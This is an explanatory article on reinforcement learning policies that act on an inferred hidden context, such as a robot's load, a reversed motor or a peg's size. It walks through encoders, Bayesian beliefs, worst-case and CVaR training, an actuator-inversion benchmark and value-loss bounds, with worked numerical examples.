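# Reinforcement learning policies that act on an inferred context: how wrong or attacked estimates cause failure, and what protects against it

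## How a policy infers its context, and three ways the estimate goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the control program of a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment pays a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

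$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

The state a policy observes often leaves out something that matters. A four-legged robot carrying a basket has joint sensors and a gyroscope but no scale, so its readings at any one instant do not reveal the basket's weight, which affects how the body moves when the legs push. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model for such cases. A contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP) is a family of decision problems with the same states and actions, plus a hidden parameter, the context, which determines how the environment behaves and which rewards it gives. For the robot, the context is the load. In medicine, it is the set of parameters that govern how a particular patient's disease develops. The paper's own example is a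 website that has to infer a customer's type from their behaviour. The paper assumes that the context is static, as does much later work.

### Ignoring the context, receiving it, inferring it

A policy can ignore the context, receive its true value as an extra input, or infer it from what has happened so far. *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) compared all three on a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, which had to cross a beam 3 m long and 8 cm wide while carrying 8 kg of sandbags on its left side. The policy with no information about the load succeeded in 41.7% of trials. Giving the policy the true values of the torso's mass, balance point and resistance to turning under the load raised success to 78.6%. Giving it estimates of those values raised success to 62.0%, a little over half as large a gain.

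The policy that scored 41.7% was trained with loads from 0 to 8 kg. This method is called domain randomisation. The designer draws a new context at random for each training episode, and the policy learns whatever works best on average over the draws. That can be enough when one way of acting is tolerable in every context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a small example where it is not enough. The context and the action can each be 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point when its action differs from the context. If the contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot see which one it is in, no policy can do better on average than random guessing, however long it is trained.

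*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested policies with and without adaptation on a real robot carrying one or two 2.5 kg battery packs on its trunk. With two packs, the policy without adaptation failed early. The adaptive policy lowered the trunk, kept all four feet on the ground for longer and travelled farther, but it also failed occasionally in the extreme settings.

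### Encoders and point estimates

The encoder is the network that turns recent history into a context estimate. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for training one on legged robots that later work has built on. In simulation, the designers know the properties of the environment and describe them with 17 numbers: the load and its position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, and the friction and height of the ground. A first network compresses these into a vector of eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with that vector as an input. The encoder then learns to reproduce the vector from only the last half second of joint movements and commands. This is possible because the difference between commanded and actual movement depends on load and friction. On the robot, the encoder updates the vector ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a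 second. When the robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet and began to slip, two components of the vector changed and stayed changed for as long as the surface was slippery.

In simulated tests over varying terrain, loads and friction, a domain-randomised policy that used no context succeeded 62.4% of the time, the policy with the encoder 73.5%, and a policy that received the true vector 76.2%. When Kumar and colleagues switched the encoder off without changing the policy, success fell to 52.1%. When they had a network estimate the physical quantities themselves instead of the compressed vector, success was 56.5%. Both rates are below the domain-randomised policy's 62.4%, which shows that a policy trained to rely on an estimate can do worse with a bad one than a policy trained without any.

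Kumar and colleagues concluded that estimating the physical quantities explicitly is difficult and unnecessary, but Ren and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is unnecessary. Their best practical policy used both a learned summary of the history and an explicit physical estimate. With 8 kg on the 8 cm beam, it succeeded in 95.3% of trials, against 91.7% for the learned summary alone, which is a small gap on 192 trials. The gap was large when the policies' view of the beam came from an onboard depth camera. With 6 kg on the same beam, the combined policy succeeded in 63% of trials, against 23% for the learned summary alone.

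### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

An encoder of this kind returns a point estimate, a single value or vector with no indication of how sure it is. The alternative is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible contexts that changes as data arrive. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, write the update, which is Bayes' rule, as

$$p(c \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{i} p(s_{i+1}, r_i \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

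The posterior probability of context *c* is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of every step, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all contexts sum to one. The likelihood of a step is the probability that *c* would have produced the next state and reward that followed.

Suppose the basket is either heavy or light, each with probability 0.5. On each stride, a heavy load makes the body sag with probability 0.8 and a light load with probability 0.2. Each sag therefore multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 4, so the belief in "heavy" is 4/5 after one sag, 16/17 after two, and 64/65, or about 98%, after three.

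A policy that uses the full distribution over contexts, called the belief, can choose better than one that uses only the most probable context. Suppose a robot has two gaits. The fast one returns 10 with a light load and −20 with a heavy one, while the slow one returns 3 with either. If the robot assigns probability 0.6 to a light load, a policy acting on the most probable context walks fast. But the expected return of walking fast is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a policy acting on the belief walks slowly. In a contextual MDP, an optimal policy needs only the current state and the belief, not the rest of the history.

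Few systems compute the belief exactly. As Hwang and colleagues point out, an exact computation needs the true transition probabilities of every context, which nobody has for a real robot, and the resulting distribution may have no finite description. Instead, an encoder learns from data to produce a summary that is good enough to act on. This makes the method practical, but it also means that the policy acts on the output of a network that can be wrong.

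### Three sources of error

In *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022) attribute inaccurate context estimates to "limited interactions, poorly constructed inference models, or intentionally injected adversarial perturbations". These three causes behave differently.

After too little interaction, an agent can compute its estimate correctly and still be wrong because it has too little data. After one sag, there is still a one-in-five chance that the load is light. More strides normally fix this, if the robot stays upright long enough to take them. Sometimes more strides don't help, because two contexts produce the same data under everything the agent has done so far. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, call such a context non-identifiable.

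A poor inference model is worse, because more data do not help. Suppose the designer swaps the two likelihoods by mistake, so that the model treats a sag as evidence of a light load. Three sags now give "light" a probability of 64/65. The policy is as confident as before, but in the wrong answer, and each further stride makes it more confident. It expects a return of about 9.5 from the fast gait, but gets −20 because the load is heavy.

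Real encoders fail less crudely. In Ren and colleagues' tests with 6 kg on one side, the encoder quickly found how far the weight had shifted the robot's balance sideways, but it overestimated the mass throughout the crossing. To prepare the policy for such errors, *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds to Kumar and colleagues' method a further round of training in which the policy of a life-sized two-legged robot receives the encoder's imperfect output instead of the true vector. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the return a policy loses because it must infer its task. One term in the bound measures how much worse the inferred vector predicts the next state and reward than the task's true identity would. The bound covers an encoder's ordinary errors but assumes that the history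 is genuine.

Tampering violates that assumption. An attacker who changes one of the three sags to a normal reading cuts the belief in "heavy" from 64/65 to 4/5, since a normal reading favours "light" by 4 to 1. Changing two cuts it to 1/5, which makes the wrong context the most probable one. The attack budget is how much an attacker may alter, or how often. In this example, altering two readings changes the robot's gait but altering one does not, so a claim that a policy withstands attack means little unless it states the budget.

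### Where tampering enters

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, groups attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policies. Four points of entry matter most for a policy that infers its context, and attacks through them cause harm in different ways.

False sensor readings corrupt the state the policy responds to at that moment. They also enter the history, so the encoder may keep producing a wrong estimate after the readings return to normal. False rewards don't change what the robot senses, but they mislead any agent that infers its task from rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies such agents.

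A physical force can mislead the encoder even when every sensor reading is correct. If someone leans on the robot, its body sags, the sensors measure the sag accurately, and the encoder may attribute it to a heavier load. Checking the sensors will not expose this attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) accordingly separates research on corrupted observations from research on disturbed dynamics, and within the latter it distinguishes forces added during an episode from physical parameters that change between episodes. Strictly speaking, only the changed parameters are a new context, although an added force can look like one.

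Finally, an experimenter can alter the estimate directly. Xu and colleagues do this by making the likelihoods in Bayes' rule inaccurate when they test their method for guarding against errors in the belief. A real attacker would seldom have such access, but the test still shows how much error the policy tolerates, whatever the cause. It does not show how hard it would be to produce that much error through the sensors.

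### Training for the worst case

Domain randomisation optimises the average, and a policy with a good average can still fail badly with one particular load. Robust training optimises the bad cases instead. The designer chooses an uncertainty set Ξ, the set of contexts (or of beliefs) against which the policy is meant to be safe, and in its strictest form the training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{c\,\in\,\Xi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \pi, c\right],$$

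that is, it looks for the policy whose expected return in its worst context is as high as possible. The idea entered reinforcement learning around 2005 as the robust MDP, in which the set contained possible transition probabilities. In adversarial training a second learner searches for the worst cases: it earns what the policy loses, within a fixed budget, and the two improve against each other.

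The drawback of a minimum is that it reflects the policy's performance in only one context. Xu and colleagues describe a self-driving car that waits to pull out into traffic. Its uncertainty set includes an aggressive driver who will not give way. Pulling out goes badly against that driver, while waiting carries the same penalty against every driver, so waiting has the better worst case. If the aggressive type stays in the set even after the other driver slows down and waves the car on, the car treats every driver as aggressive and blocks the road.

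Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, produce the same effect on a small grid with a rewarding goal in one corner and scattered cells that end the run with a penalty. An ordinary planner walks to the goal, but one that guards against a large set of disturbances avoids the path to it altogether. They give the example of a narrow bridge on the only route. If the adversary may completely scramble the agent's movements or senses during the crossing, no policy can succeed and the agent has nothing to learn from. If the adversary is too weak, training teaches no robustness. Their method adjusts the strength of the attack from place to place so that a fixed share of the gap between the undisturbed and worst-case returns always remains achievable. A planner trained this way reaches the goal on the grid.

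The size of the set poses a similar problem, because the designer has to choose it before knowing whether a set that is too large or one that is too small would do more harm. Xie and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a large set may underperform in every environment, and that a small set may not contain the one the robot ends up in.

### Between the average and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure long used in finance, lets the designer choose a compromise between the mean and the worst-case return. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. If a policy earns 10, 8, 6, 2 and −6 in five equally likely contexts, its mean return is 4 and its worst is −6. At α = 0.4, the CVaR is the average of the two lowest returns, 2 and −6, which is −2. At α = 1 the CVaR equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst return.

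Changing α can change which policy is preferred. A more cautious policy that earns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the same contexts has a mean of 3, below the other policy's 4, but its CVaR at 0.4 is 1.5, above the other policy's −2. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example in which one policy has the better average over weather and traffic conditions and another does better in the dangerous ones. A passenger may well prefer the second, even if it is slower than necessary on an easy road. The paper also explains that the minimum return can be a poor target. In some medical treatments a fatal outcome is unavoidable in the worst case, so every policy has the same minimum and it can't be used to choose between them.

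Greenberg and colleagues rank whole tasks by their average return, so their measure protects against hard contexts but not against an unlucky run in an easy one. Training only on the worst tenth of the tasks in each batch would discard nine-tenths of the data, so Greenberg and colleagues instead learn which tasks are hard and draw those more often. Papers differ in which way the CVaR scale runs. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), CVaR at 0.9 is the average over the hardest 10% of tasks, which Greenberg and colleagues would write as α = 0.1.

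### Contexts outside the training range

All of these methods train on some range of contexts. Contexts inside that range are called in-distribution, and those outside it out-of-distribution. Ren and colleagues trained their robots with loads of up to 8 kg. On the narrowest beam, their best practical policy scored 95.3% with 8 kg but 69.8% with 10 kg, and the version with the depth camera stayed below 50% at 12 kg on every beam width they tried. The encoder was partly responsible, because its errors in estimating mass grew for loads outside the training range. But the policy that received the true physical values, without a learned summary of the history, also deteriorated between 10 and 12 kg, because it had never learned how to act with such heavy loads.

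Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, find the same gap in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded data. When a task lies outside the training range, the encoder outputs a vector unlike any the policy was trained on. A better encoder does not close this gap, and one that packs the training tasks more tightly together widens it. They instead change the policy's training by pushing the training vectors outward from their common centre and using a set of learned models to predict what would happen there. The policy then trains on the predicted steps, with less weight on those where the models' predictions differ. Compared with five earlier methods, theirs had the highest average return outside the training range in all eight families of simulated control tasks. The gain applies to more extreme values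 of a quantity that already varied in training, such as a more distant goal, and the paper leaves qualitatively different tasks out of scope.

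## Reversed actuators: how a small error in the estimate becomes a large loss

When the hidden context is a load, a small error in the estimate usually does little harm. A robot that mistakes an 8 kg load for a 9 kg one pushes slightly too hard. Errors do more harm in other contexts, such as when a motor is wired backwards and the command that used to move the robot left now moves it right. The correct action for one wiring is then wrong for the other, and an action halfway between the two is useless for both.

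*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem actuator inversion. An actuator is a motor or other device that turns a command into movement. The paper's everyday example is using a colleague's laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way, so every practised swipe has the wrong effect and trying harder does not help. In machines, the causes include reversed wiring, mirrored joints and a mismatch between two coordinate systems. A simulated lunar lander with flipped engines, discussed in the section on football teams, has the same problem.

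Formally, the context *c* is +1 or −1 and multiplies the action before it takes effect:

$$P^{c}(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s,\, c\cdot a).$$

If the policy gets an actuator's sign wrong, each correction increases the error, and the larger error then produces a larger correction. Suppose a controller removes half of the robot's distance from its target at every step. With the sign reversed, the same correction adds half. After ten steps, a robot that started 1 cm off target is within 0.01 mm of it if the estimated sign is correct, and 58 cm away if the sign is wrong.

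### Why a policy that ignores the context fails

Take any policy π that sees only the current state, and let −π be its mirror image, which gives the opposite command in every state. Running π on reversed motors has the same effect as running −π on normal ones. If both contexts are equally likely, the average return of π is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi) + J(-\pi)\right],$$

where *J* is the return on normal motors. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 100 and missing it earns nothing, and that whenever π heads for the goal, −π heads away from it. The two returns then add up to at most 100, so π averages at most 50. Benad and colleagues prove the general version: if the two returns never add up to more than 2Δ, no such policy can average more than Δ, however long it trains. Biedenkapp's guessing game with two actions has the same structure.

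The proof covers only policies without memory. A policy that stores its recent commands can detect that they have the opposite of the intended effect, but it is then inferring the context instead of ignoring it.

Benad and colleagues call a set of contexts non-overlapping if no policy that sees only the state can come within some fixed margin of the best possible return in all of them. If the contexts overlap, one such policy can do nearly as well as possible in every one. The difference shows in a simple task where the agent pushes a mass across a plane to a goal. When the mass and the friction varied, domain randomisation scored 72 out of 100 on the contexts it had trained on. When the mass and the sign of the force varied, it scored 17. Benad and colleagues' method, which infers the context, scored 81 in the first case and 78 in the second.

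### How the encoder finds the sign

The encoder receives a window of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the change in state that followed. A push to the right followed by an acceleration to the left indicates reversed motors, so in principle very few transitions are enough to detect the reversal. The window holds the last 24 transitions in the simplest tasks and the last 128 in the simulated robots. The encoder draws a random fifth of these, about 25 of the 128, reads them in random order and compresses them into a vector of eight numbers.

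Nobody tells the encoder the true context. It learns together with a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next change in state from the current state, the command and the vector. The two networks minimise the squared error of that prediction,

$$L = \lVert \widehat{\Delta s}_{t+1} - \Delta s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

If the vector represents the wrong sign, the model predicts movement in the wrong direction, with a large error, so the sign is among the first things the encoder learns. In the sliding-mass task, the policy's return rose sharply when the vector began to represent the sign. In the cart-pole task, it rose gradually, because balancing earns some reward at every step even while the sign is uncertain.

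Benad and colleagues randomly blank out parts of the window during training to make the encoder less dependent on any single reading. In their final method, each state, command and change in state has a 40% chance of being blanked out.

Their tests leave out an obvious source of error, a context that changes during an episode. If a motor's polarity reversed halfway through, the window would hold evidence for both signs. In training, the windows also start out full of transitions from random actions, so the policy never has to act on an empty history.

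### Extra input or generated weights

A policy can use the vector in two ways. The common one is concatenation, which means appending the vector to the state and feeding both into the policy network. Biedenkapp calls this "no silver bullet" because some learning algorithms handle it better than others and it can require quite different training settings. The alternative is a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the vector as input and outputs some of the policy network's weights.

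The difference matters here because the policy has to multiply. If the best action on normal motors is π(*s*), the best action in general is *c* · π(*s*). A standard network takes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero (ReLU), so the function it computes consists of flat pieces joined at edges. The product of a state *s* and an estimate *z* is curved, because its slope in *s* changes continuously with *z*. A network that receives *s* and *z* side by side can therefore only approximate the product, by dividing the inputs into many regions with a different rule in each. Near the border between two regions, a slight error in *z* can change the action a lot.

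A hypernetwork can represent the product exactly. The policy network computes two features, ReLU(*s*) and ReLU(−*s*), and the hypernetwork sets their weights to *z* and −*z*:

$$z\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - z\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = z\cdot s .$$

With this rule, an estimate of 0.8 instead of 1 gives a push in the right direction at 80% of the right strength. The direction reverses only if the estimate crosses zero.

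This argument applies only to estimates that range over an interval. If *z* were always exactly +1 or −1, an ordinary network could also represent the flip exactly, so the hypernetwork's advantage is in how the policy behaves between those values. A hypernetwork also does not guarantee tolerance of small errors. Benad and colleagues note that it can turn a small disturbance in the vector into a large change in the weights, which is one of their reasons for blanking out parts of the window.

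Their method, DMA\*-SH, uses one hypernetwork for three networks: the dynamics model, the policy, and the network that estimates returns during training. The hypernetwork learns only from the dynamics model's prediction errors. When they let the policy's training signal alter it, returns fell almost to zero in the non-overlapping tasks they tried. Their explanation is that a policy with the wrong sign gets sparse or misleading rewards early in training, while prediction errors are informative from the first transition.

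### The benchmark and its scores

Benad and colleagues' Actuator Inversion Benchmark has fourteen main tasks. Nine have non-overlapping contexts: five flip the sign of the action, three swap two control channels, and one has a continuous parameter that reverses the required action when it passes through zero. The other five vary only quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength. Each task draws 20 training contexts, 20 test contexts from the same ranges, and 20 test contexts from outside them. For the sliding mass, training covers masses from 0.5 to 1.5, and the tests outside that range use 0.1 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.0.

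Both signs occur in training, so a "held-out" context combines a familiar sign with an unfamiliar mass or length. The scores therefore don't measure how the policy handles kinds of reversal that were absent from training.

The baselines differ in what they know about the context and how they use it. Concat and Decision Adapter receive the true context. Amago-2 has a general-purpose memory and more parameters than the others. DMA is the basic encoder with concatenation, and DMA\* adds the blanking and normalises the encoder's inputs and outputs. DMA-Pearl's encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors. The scores range from 0 to 1 and summarise ten training runs per method.

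| Policy | Context information | Non-overlapping, training contexts | Non-overlapping, held-out | Overlapping, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Amago-2 | memory of recent steps | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Concat | true value, extra input | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Decision Adapter | true value, generates weights | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| DMA | estimate, extra input | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
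| DMA-Pearl | estimate with a distribution, extra input | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DMA\* | improved estimate, extra input | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| DMA\*-SH | improved estimate, generates weights | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

On the held-out non-overlapping contexts, DMA\*-SH scored almost twice as high as domain randomisation. Some of that gap arises because Benad and colleagues sorted the tasks partly by how badly policies without context information did. The context hardly matters on the overlapping tasks, where the best and worst methods' scores differ by 0.05.

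The scores only partly support the claim that concatenation suffers more from a noisy estimate. On the training contexts, generating weights beat concatenation by 0.05 with an estimate and by 0.01 with the true value, which fits the claim. On the held-out contexts, however, the gap was 0.05 both with an estimate (0.73 against 0.68) and with the true value (0.69 against 0.64), even though the true value has no noise. A direct test would disturb the vector by known amounts and measure how quickly each kind of policy fails.

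Surprisingly, the policy that used an estimate beat policies that received the true context. For the sliding mass, the sign matters a great deal and the exact mass very little. Benad and colleagues suggest that Concat, which receives both, learns to depend on fine differences in mass that no longer hold outside the training range. The vector in DMA\*-SH carried less information about the full context than the one in DMA, and DMA\*-SH performed better.

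DMA-Pearl had the best score on the held-out overlapping tasks but fell well behind on the non-overlapping ones. Its training pulls the distribution towards a single bell curve centred on zero, which suits quantities that vary smoothly. But when a motor may be reversed, this favours vectors halfway between the two signs, which correspond to neither context. VariBAD, another method with a bell-curve prior, worked well with varying friction but did poorly when the sign could flip.

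All of these results come from simulation. Benad and colleagues say the natural next test is on real robots with degraded actuators and swapped channels, and they warn that errors in the learned dynamics model can spread to the context estimate.

### From an error in the context to a loss of value

To see how much reward a policy can lose in general by acting on a wrong context, let *c* be the true context and *ĉ* the estimated one, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both. For each state and action, take the L1 distance between the two contexts' transition probabilities, which is the sum over all next states of the absolute difference in probability. Let *e* be the largest of these distances, which can range from 0 to 2. If *e* = 0.01, the two contexts disagree about where at most half a percent of the probability goes for any state and action.

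Fix a policy and write *V* for its value, the expected discounted return from a given state. The difference between its values in the two contexts has two parts:

$$V_c(s) - V_{\hat c}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P_c(s')\,[V_c(s') - V_{\hat c}(s')] + \gamma \sum_{s'} [P_c(s') - P_{\hat c}(s')]\,V_{\hat c}(s'),$$

where both sums are averages over the policy's actions in state *s*. Let *D* be the largest such difference over all states. The first sum is then at most *D*. In the second, the differences in probability add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from *V* changes nothing. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is therefore at most *e*/(2(1 − γ)). Putting the two together gives *D* ≤ γ*D* + γ*e*/(2(1 − γ)), or

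$$D \le \frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and *e* = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, when the highest possible return is 100.

The loss from acting optimally for the wrong context can be as large as 2*D*, because the best policy for *c* may earn up to *D* less in *ĉ* than in *c*, while the policy chosen for *ĉ* may earn up to *D* more in *ĉ* than in *c*. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) proves a result with the same factor of two for policies learned in an approximate model. In the example, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 99 out of 100, which rules out very little.

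This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an imperfect model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With γ = 0.9, the same *e* gives a bound of 0.45 out of 10. Errors in the predicted reward are much less serious. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1 point out of 100.

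The bound is somewhat pessimistic. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step but has a 0.5% chance at each step of breaking down for good, while in the estimated context it never breaks down. Here too *e* is 0.01. The estimated value is 100 and the true value is 66.9, a gap of 33.1, which is the largest possible for any pair of contexts with the same *e* and γ. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a bound that equals the largest possible gap and grows more slowly than in proportion to *e*. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further gains must come from how a model learns, not from better analysis.

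A designer can use the bound only to show that a policy need not tell two contexts apart, because their transition probabilities are close enough that confusing them is harmless. They must be very close, since guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points out of 100 at γ = 0.99 requires *e* to be below about 0.0005.

The bound gives very little information in the other direction. With reversed motors and no randomness, the same push leads to different states in the two contexts, so *e* takes its maximum of 2 and the bound is 9,900 on a scale that ends at 100. A tiny change in mass also gives *e* = 2, because L1 distance measures only whether the next states differ, not by how much. Chapman and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far apart the next states lie. But their approach requires transitions and policies that change smoothly, and its condition on the discount factor is severe at γ = 0.99.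 The smoothness requirement also excludes reversed motors. In the benchmark task with a continuous parameter, the dynamics vary smoothly, but the best action jumps from one direction to the other as the parameter passes zero.

A large *e* also does not mean that the policy needs to know the context. Changing gravity alters the dynamics of a simulated walker a great deal, but domain randomisation did about as well there as the methods that used the context. The bound also assumes that the policy never corrects a wrong estimate, although an encoder may do so within a few steps, and it does not account for how often the encoder is wrong.

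The task-inference lemma in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* has nearly the same form:

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε_R and ε_P are the errors in reward and transition probabilities, and rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Subtracting 1/2 from rewards between 0 and 1 gives R_max = 1/2, which reproduces the bound above when the rewards agree. These errors measure only how much a learned model's predictions differ when it uses the inferred vector instead of the task's true identity. The lemma does not account for the model being wrong about the world with both inputs, so the paper's full theorem adds separate terms for the model's own error and for information lost in compressing the state.

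The paper also estimated these errors during training, using extra networks that received the true task identity. Inferring the task produced the largest error in most experiments, so the encoder is the natural place to look for improvement, at least in those tasks. But the estimates come from sampled transitions, while the theorem needs the worst error over all states and actions, which nobody can observe directly.

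### An illustration: when to act on the estimate

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that acting on the estimated context gains 10 if the estimate is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, while a cautious action earns 0 either way. If the estimate is right with probability *p*, acting on it pays when

$$10p - 100(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \tfrac{100}{110} \approx 0.91 .$$

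An encoder that is right 90% of the time is not quite accurate enough to act on, because acting loses 1 on average and standing still would be better. At 95%, acting gains 4.5 on average. In the earlier example of the sagging robot, the probability was 0.8 after one sag and 0.94 after two, so with these stakes the robot should wait for the second sag before acting.

The cautious action usually causes some loss too. If that loss is 5, for example because a hovering drone drains its battery, the threshold drops to about 0.86. Caution can also provide information, as when a brief, weak push reveals a motor's sign at little risk. This is a reason to wait even when the probability is somewhat above the threshold.

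To apply the rule, the designer needs a calibrated probability and a cautious fallback behaviour, such as the one used by the four-legged robot discussed later. DMA\*-SH provides neither, because its encoder returns only a point estimate and the policy acts on that estimate at every step.

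## Inserting a peg of unknown size: too little interaction to know the context

A policy can tell a reversed motor from a normal one after a few movements, but it can identify some other contexts only when it is too late to use them. Xie and colleagues built a simulated task around such a case. A robot arm with seven joints has to push a peg into one of two boxes. The near box has a small hole that fits only the smaller pegs. The far box takes every peg, but the arm needs longer to reach it. An episode lasts 50 steps, enough time to try only one box, and the arm earns a point for each step the peg is in a box. The near box is therefore better for a small peg and the far box for a large one.

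Two things vary from episode to episode: the arm's step size, meaning how far it moves for a given command, and the size of the peg. A few commands are enough to reveal the step size. The largest peg is 1.8 times the size of the smallest, but the arm senses only its own joints and the position of its hand, so it can't detect the peg's size until the peg touches a box, and by then the arm has already made its choice.

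### Non-identifiable and critical contexts

Let $P^{c,\pi}(h_t)$ be the probability distribution over histories up to step *t* when policy π acts in context *c*. Xie and colleagues call *c* non-identifiable from such a history if at least one other context *c′* produces exactly the same distribution:

$$P^{c,\pi}(h_t) = P^{c',\pi}(h_t).$$

The two contexts then have equal likelihoods in Bayes' rule, so the belief keeps its initial odds between them. A different policy or more time would help, since both appear in the definition, but a better encoder would not. For example, the arm's observations show whether the peg is too large only after the arm has pushed it against the near box. Exact equality is rare in practice, so Xie and colleagues suggest the entropy of the belief, a measure of how widely it is spread, as a rough guide to how hard a context is to identify.

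Many contexts that an agent cannot tell apart don't matter. Two pegs that both fit the near hole call for the same action. To separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones, Xie and colleagues take all the contexts *C′* that look the same as *c* while the agent follows the best policy for *c*, and define the gap

$$D(c) = \max_{c'\in C'}\left[\,G^{c}_{\pi^*(c)} - G^{c}_{\pi^*(c')}\right].$$

The first term is the return in *c* of the policy that is best for *c*, and the second is the return in *c* of the policy that is best for *c′*. A context is critical if the difference between them is large, though the paper sets no threshold.

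As an invented example, suppose a small peg yields a return of 30 in the near box and 20 in the far one, while a large peg yields 0 and 20. Mistaking a small peg for a large one then lowers the return by 10, and the opposite mistake lowers it by 20. If three pegs in four are small, the near box yields 22.5 on average and the far box 20, so a policy that maximises the average return picks the near box and fails with every large peg. CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average return over the worse half of cases. For the near box, half of those cases are failures and half are small pegs that fit, so its CVaR is 15, against 20 for the far box. A policy that maximises CVaR therefore picks the far box, even though it starts from the same correct belief as the first policy.

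Xie and colleagues say they aim to keep the largest gap as small as possible, but their algorithm maximises the CVaR of the return. Both objectives lead to the far box in the example, but they can differ. If every policy does badly in some context, the gap there is small but the return is low, so an algorithm based on CVaR gives that context a lot of weight even though better choices can gain little in it.

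A simpler task shows the difference between the two kinds of unknown. A point has to travel around a roundabout, with a better score for a tight turn and a penalty for touching the roundabout. In one version the point's speed varies, which a single step reveals. In the other the roundabout's size varies, which only a collision reveals. When the speed was unknown, a policy that inferred the context had a better worst case than a robust policy that did not, but the robust policy did better when the size was unknown. In that version, the inferring policy tended to cut the corner and hit the roundabout, while the robust one always steered around the largest size in the range it was given, even when the real roundabout was small.

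### How SIRSA works

Xie and colleagues' method, System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation (SIRSA), combines the two approaches. Each episode begins with an uncertainty set, which has a centre μ and a width σ for each unknown parameter. For the peg task, the set is a rough initial guess at the step size and peg size.

Four networks then predict the context, each from the current uncertainty set and the recent history. During training the true context is available, and the networks learn to minimise the squared error of their predictions. The mean and standard deviation of the four predictions become the new set:

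$$\mu_{t+1} = \operatorname{mean}_j f_j(\mu_t,\sigma_t,h_t), \qquad \sigma_{t+1} = \operatorname{std}_j f_j(\mu_t,\sigma_t,h_t).$$

Suppose the networks predict step sizes of 1.18, 1.20, 1.21 and 1.21, and peg sizes of 0.014, 0.016, 0.019 and 0.021. The new set has a step size of 1.20 with a width of about 0.01, and a peg size of 0.0175 with a width of about 0.0027. The step size is nearly settled, but the peg could still be small or large. The calculation repeats at every step, starting from the latest set.

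The policy receives the current state and the uncertainty set. It learns from a critic, a network that predicts the return of an action given a specific context. To update the policy, SIRSA draws 50 contexts from the set and uses the critic to score the policy's action in each. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average of the lowest fraction α of the scores, which is the lowest 25 when α = 0.5. The arm does not have to act in all 50 contexts, because the critic can score an action without a trial. On the peg task, SIRSA maximises the ordinary average for the first half of training and the average of the lowest fraction for the second half.

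As the set shrinks, the 50 contexts become more alike, and their worst half gets closer to the average. The policy should therefore be cautious about the peg but not about the step size.

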